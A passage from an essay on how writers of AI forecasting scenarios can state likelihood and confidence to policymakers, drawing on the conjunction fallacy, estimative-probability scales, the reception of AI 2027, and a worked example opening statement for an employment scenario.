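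The theorists can respond to the problem of the third future by proposing that planners redesign the policy instead of switching to waiting. If long contracts are the weakness, the government could pay extra for contracts that it can cancel. Suppose this version costs 15 if progress is slow, 45 if it is fast and 20 if the technology becomes obsolete. Its largest regret is 20, compared with 60 for waiting and 90 for the original policy. This is an advantage of the method, because planners might never have thought of a better contract by arguing about probabilities alone.

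But the government still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra cost. Contracts that it can cancel cost 5 more than the original ones in the first two futures and save 70 in the third. Their expected loss is lower only if the third future has more than a 1 in 15 chance. After redesigning the policy, the government needs to know less about the future, but it still has to judge roughly how likely the third one is.

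The method is also harder to use for AI than for water. Engineers know roughly how rain reaches a reservoir, so they can build a model and use it to test a plan against hundreds of possible futures. Nobody has an equally trustworthy model of how AI will affect jobs, wars or treaties. A ministry can still test its policies against a few written scenarios, as the Australian researchers did, but with so few it is more likely to miss the combination of events that would make a policy fail.

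## How to state a scenario's uncertainty to policymakers

An official who reads scenarios will form an impression of how likely each one is, even if its writers give no probability. The details that make a scenario useful for testing a policy also tend to make it seem more likely than it is.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension, because every future with both includes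 a suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. Similarly, the average estimate for a 30% drop in American oil consumption was 0.22%, but it was 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic increase in oil prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted herself. The word "invasion" may even have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked, in which case the lower figure was the mistaken one. Either way, the description changed the estimate. Two ministers could similarly assign different probabilities to the same outcome if one read the full scenario and the other read a one-line summary.

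Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Someone reading about an AI takeover that follows the automation of AI research may think mainly about whether the automation would lead to a takeover, and forget to allow for the chance that the automation never happens.

They also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A reader of *AI 2040* can follow the treaty between the United States and China from one stage to the next. The treaty could also fail for many reasons, but none is likely enough on its own to include in the scenario, so failure is harder to imagine than success even if it is more probable.

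The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the 1983 findings to futurists, who might write detailed and plausible histories of the future in which a few strong claims make many unsupported ones seem credible. Readers can learn to spot the error when they see the detailed version beside a plainer one, but published scenarios seldom include the plainer version.

People who work through scenarios themselves can make the related mistake of giving the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, asked experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), which discusses Tetlock's book on the research, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. The exercise also led experts to raise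 their probabilities for events that did not happen. It most affected open-minded experts working on their own specialty, probably because they could think of the most ways for things to go differently.

Suppose an official reads four AI scenarios that cover every possibility and gives them chances of 50%, 45%, 35% and 28%, which add up to 158%. She can divide each figure by 1.58 to get 32%, 28%, 22% and 18%. These add up to 100%, but if vividness inflated the most vivid scenario's figure the most, that scenario's share will still be too large. The total is easy to check, and trainers in a later forecasting tournament taught people to check it.

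Tetlock's result is compatible with Schoemaker's finding that scenarios can widen people's overly narrow ranges. Scenarios may help an official who is sure of one future take others more seriously, but they may lead an official who has already considered several to overestimate how likely each one is.

Rewording a question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question, even though the second group is part of the first. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fit each description, the share who made this mistake fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. These students had no training in statistics, and the question was much simpler than any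 about AI. People were also much harder to correct on another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a woman's personality and occupation. Still, a scenario team can easily state its estimates as a number of futures out of 100.

### The year in the title

The AI Futures Project named *AI 2027* after the year its authors thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. Their median estimates were all later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. The project originally explained this in the first footnote, where it described the median only as "somewhat longer" than the story's date. In November 2025 it moved the explanation to the foreword, but the years 2028 and 2035 are still in a footnote, among the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland.

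The speed of events needs a separate explanation. In the story, AI systems take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The AI Futures Project calls that pace roughly its median guess and thinks the change could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The story therefore combines a most likely date with a median speed, and a reader who missed the notes would not know that either was uncertain.

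At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, and many journalists treated it as a retreat. *The Guardian* ran a headline about an AI expert who "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the team as "backpedaling". The team replied in January that it had never been confident of 2027, and that several articles had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Some had also mistaken the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's, when the default settings were Lifland's.

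These mistakes made the change look much larger than it was. eWeek gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, so a reader who compared it with the date in the story would have seen a delay of about seven years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. eWeek did report that 2027 had been only a "central estimate" from the start, but many readers would take that to mean the median, and 2027 was not the median.

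The journalists had some excuse, because people remember a title better than a footnote and the forecasts had moved later. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also apologised for circulating a graph that did not represent its model's typical behaviour. Other critics objected to the substance of the story, which a better title would not have changed. eWeek mentions the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, who dismissed its direst parts as speculative fiction that distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation.

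The team also deserves some credit for stating the difference between the story and its medians from the first day, and for publishing a history of its forecasts in January that went back to 2018. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022, before moving later again in 2025. Anyone who saw that list would have been less surprised by another change. The supposed retreat was also short. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" when the dates moved earlier again.

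A vaguer title would have caused less confusion but might have attracted fewer readers. The team could have kept the title and printed one sentence under it, such as "This is faster than we expect; our median dates range from 2028 to 2035."

### Words and numbers

A reader commenting on the January post suggested that the team describe probabilities more consistently by using the "words of estimative probability" that intelligence analysts use. The phrase comes from Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates. In March 1951 his analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department planner later asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the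 wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed giving a few phrases fixed meanings. "Probable", for example, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. AI companies have not adopted anything similar, so Redwood Research had to guess what Anthropic meant by "we expect".

A fixed vocabulary works only if readers know it. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities they conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and access to the IPCC's table of definitions did little to help. Putting numbers next to the words in each sentence helped more. Budescu's team found the same pattern in 2014 among thousands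 of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, though many misreadings remained even with numbers. A scenario team that calls a disaster "very unlikely" and defines the term in an appendix should therefore expect many readers to think the disaster considerably more likely than the team does.

Some experts worry that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. A numerical range had little effect on trust. A verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust slightly more. This is encouraging, but the figures described the present or recent past. A forecast of AGI with a seven-year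 range is also much less certain than an unemployment figure that could be off by a few per cent, and a minister might be less patient with it.

Another worry is that numbers seem more scientific than they are. Mark Lowenthal warns in his textbook on intelligence that a numerical probability may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether this misleads officials, in experiments that included national security professionals. Participants read proposals for risky actions, such as a drone strike, with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Numbers seem to have made participants more cautious, since those who saw them were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering further information.

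But Friedman and his co-authors also found that people who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they answered in numbers, especially if they were poor forecasters. Numbers may therefore cause more overconfidence in the people who produce them than in the people who read them. Scenario writers can reduce this risk by asking experienced forecasters for estimates, or at least by averaging several people's answers.

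Vague wording also loses information. Researchers took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them to the few levels that common phrases can express, including the phrases recommended to American intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Most of the questions would be settled within about a year, so the result is good evidence for stating a precise chance that AI passes a certain test next spring, but much weaker evidence for distinguishing 30% from 35% on a question about 2035.

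Experts can still disagree when they state their uncertainty in numbers, and a leader may not know what to do with their disagreement. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock described how President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Pakistan. Their answers ranged from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%. Obama reportedly treated the question as a coin toss and later complained that such probabilities disguised uncertainty. His complaint was reasonable, because advisers with much the same evidence had given very different figures. But 75% summarised their opinions better than 50% did, and he could have asked the advisers who said 35% and 95% what each had noticed.

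Numbers alone may also fail to persuade. In the 1970s, Lanir and Kahneman carried out a classified project on decision-making for Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon. According to Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project*, they reported that the failure of a peace effort would raise the chance of war with Syria by 10%, and the response was that 10% was a small difference. Kahneman concluded that people need a story and never make a decision because of a number. The number may also have been unclear, since a 10% rise from a 20% chance could mean 22% or 30%. A scenario already supplies the story, so its writers mainly need to add unambiguous numbers.

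### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the grounds are for an estimate of that probability. An analyst can give two events the same likelihood with very different confidence. For example, the chance of heads might be put at 50% both for a coin that landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed, but the first estimate deserves much more confidence.

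People often confuse likelihood with confidence. "Low confidence" can sound like "unlikely", although an analyst can have low confidence in an estimate that an event is 90% likely. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in 2018 that "confidence" can refer to how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, or how much the estimate might change with new information. Writers can avoid the ambiguity by saying which of these makes their confidence low.

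The IPCC and the American and British intelligence services have official scales for likelihood, but they use many of the same words for different ranges of probability.

| Wording | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Not used | 95–99% | 95% or more |
| Very likely, highly likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not, roughly even chance, realistic possibility | 33–66% | 45–55% | 40% to just under 50% |
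| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |

An event with a 40% chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event that is "very likely" is also "likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges because its designers did not want analysts to argue about whether a chance was 77% or 79%.

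The intelligence services rate confidence as low, moderate or high. The IPCC uses five levels, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. American intelligence analysts must not put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. IPCC authors sometimes combine the two.

AI scenarios circulate internationally more easily than intelligence reports do, so a team that writes "likely" for readers in London, Washington and Geneva should print the probability it means beside the word.

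### Whether "not a prediction" works

Most AI scenarios carry the disclaimer "not a prediction", but no published experiment seems to have compared people who read the same scenario with and without it. The disclaimer's effect on officials is therefore unknown.

Telling policymakers that a scenario is hypothetical may not stop it from seeming more likely to them. The closest evidence is a 1977 study in which the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave students a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Even students who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical judged it more likely, after explaining how it could have happened, than students who had not explained it did. These students wrote their own explanations, so the effect on someone who only reads a scenario could be smaller. Some investors also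 seem to have sold shares after reading Citrini's scenario of an economic crisis, despite its disclaimer.

The same disclaimer is also used for very different claims. A reader could reasonably give a 5% chance to Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox present as a proposal, and a 25% chance to the OECD's stall scenario, so she learns very little from it about how likely either is.

Researchers could cheaply test whether the disclaimer "not a prediction" affects how officials judge a scenario. They could give each official the same scenario with either no disclaimer, "not a prediction" or a stated probability, and ask how likely the main events were. If officials gave similar answers with "not a prediction" and with no disclaimer, the disclaimer would mainly protect the writers from blame.

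### A report and a testimony

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was published in February and backed by more than 30 countries. They consider it plausible that progress in AI capabilities up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They give reasons for each. For example, a shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. They also consider current trends consistent with continued improvement.

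This is a careful description of the possibilities, but a minister cannot learn from it whether the experts think an acceleration has a 5% or a 50% chance. A group that large, answerable to so many governments, might never agree on a number, but it would not need to. Each expert could give an estimate anonymously, and the report could print the median and the range, as surveys of AI experts already do. Even a range as wide as 2% to 70% would be useful, because it would show how much the experts disagree.

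Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that his team thought the automation of all AI research "could happen any year now", which by itself is too vague to give a probability or a deadline. He then said, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The second statement is short enough to say aloud, and it contains a probability, a deadline and a clear sign that this is one person's guess.

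Kokotajlo's statement still left out important information. He gave no rule for deciding when a company has automated its research. In his five-minute talk, he also did not say whether the 50% was conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, as all his team's forecasts had been in August. That condition matters because he was asking the senators to slow AI research down. If they did and research was not automated by 2028, a critic could say that the forecast had failed, and Kokotajlo could say that the policy had worked.

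Other claims in the talk had no probability attached. He said that AI systems' behavior in tests will "soon" provide almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations, but he gave no date. He also compared METR's limited access to OpenAI to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The comparison is a memorable explanation of a real restriction, but it may also make a disaster seem more likely without adding evidence that it is.

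He did offer a useful signpost by which the government could tell whether a promise to slow down was genuine. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly use about half of their computing power for AI research, and he suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. He said that if companies really slowed down, the trend in their progress towards automating research would bend downwards.

Some of the subcommittee's discussion did not require a forecast. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI companies should pay for damage their systems cause. His argument rests largely on an incident that had already happened, so a senator could accept it whether she expects automated research in 2028 or 2048. A decision to slow the companies down depends much more on the date. Within two months of the hearing, Kokotajlo's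 team had moved its expected date forward to 2027.

### A worked opening statement

The following statement introduces an invented scenario, written for the British government in January 2027. It would fit on one page in front of the story. It begins with the purpose:

> This story describes how AI could take over much of the clerical work in banks, insurers and government offices by 2030. We wrote it to help the employment ministry find out whether its benefits and retraining schemes would cope with the job losses. Events in the story happen sooner than we expect them to. Our median date for these job losses is 2033.

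*AI 2027* is the reason for the last two sentences. A reader who sees the median beside the story's date will not mistake the story for a schedule, and a journalist can compare that median with the next one the team publishes.

> In about 30 of 100 ways the next few years could go, the official count of clerical jobs falls by at least 15% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029. In 12 of those 30, unemployment also rises above 7% during 2030. It does so in about 5 of the other 70, for other reasons.

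These forecasts count futures, following Tversky and Kahneman's most successful wording. The counts make it obvious that mass job losses followed by high unemployment (12%) cannot be likelier than mass job losses alone (30%). The last 5 futures show that high unemployment can also come about in other ways, which brings its total chance to 17%. Official statistics will settle both forecasts. Each figure appears in the sentence it belongs to because Budescu's readers made little use of a separate table. The wording also makes clear that the figures are chances of events, not shares of experts who would pick the story as the best match, a confusion the LEAP survey caused.

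> The six of us gave answers between 15 and 50 for the first figure. We have low confidence in it, because AI has never replaced office workers on this scale and another year of employment data could change our minds.

Obama's advisers disagreed just as widely, and a minister who heard only their median estimate would not have known about the disagreement. The explanation of "low confidence" makes clear that the evidence is thin and the estimate could change. It is in a separate sentence from the likelihood, as the rules for American analysts require.

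> The other details are illustrative. We invented the companies, the minister who resigns, and the computer failure that stops pension payments for three weeks in March 2029. That exact failure has less than a 1% chance of happening, but we included it to show what happens when an office no longer has the staff to make payments by hand.

Invented details, like the government contract in *AI 2027*, make a story easier to use. But Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave a higher probability when they read a more detailed description, so before presenting such details, writers should say which ones they do not believe.

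> We left out a future in which AI stops improving because we give it only a 5% chance. We also left out a war over Taiwan, because other departments already plan for one, not because we judged it too unlikely to matter.

The Centre for Future Generations removed most of its combinations because they were irrelevant and others because they were unrealistic. An official who doesn't know which reason applied may assume that every omitted combination is improbable. She may also want to challenge the 5% figure, which she can do only if the team publishes it.

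> Our forecasts apply only if Parliament passes no law before 2030 requiring a person to approve each automated decision.

If the AI Futures Project had written down what government action its forecasts assumed, its forecasters would all have worked from the same assumption, and Kokotajlo's 50% would have been clearer to the senators. The stated condition has to be narrow, because a team whose forecast didn't count whenever "policy changes" could excuse almost any failure.

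> If the number of advertised jobs for insurance claims handlers falls by a quarter between January and September 2027, we will raise our estimate for clerical job losses from 30% to about 63%. If it does not, we will lower the estimate to about 17%.

These figures assume that the signpost has a 60% chance of appearing if the job losses are coming and a 15% chance if they are not. Committing to them in advance makes it harder for the team to explain the result away. It also makes clear to journalists that a lower estimate in September would be a planned revision rather than a retreat. Somebody will probably still be publishing job advertisement figures when the ministry needs them, which is less certain for METR's task-length scores.

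> This version expires on 1 November 2027, when we will publish a new one. A group that had no part in writing our forecasts will grade them.

The OECD's stall scenario was out of date by the month it was published. Between December 31, 2025 and mid-August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new model, a clarification, a set of grades and two forecast updates, while the original story stayed online with its original dates. Ten months is therefore a long time for an AI scenario to go without revision, though it may suit a scenario about employment, where the figures change more slowly. If the ministry needs the scenario for a budget it will settle in spring 2028, the team should choose a revision date that leaves officials enough time to change their plans.
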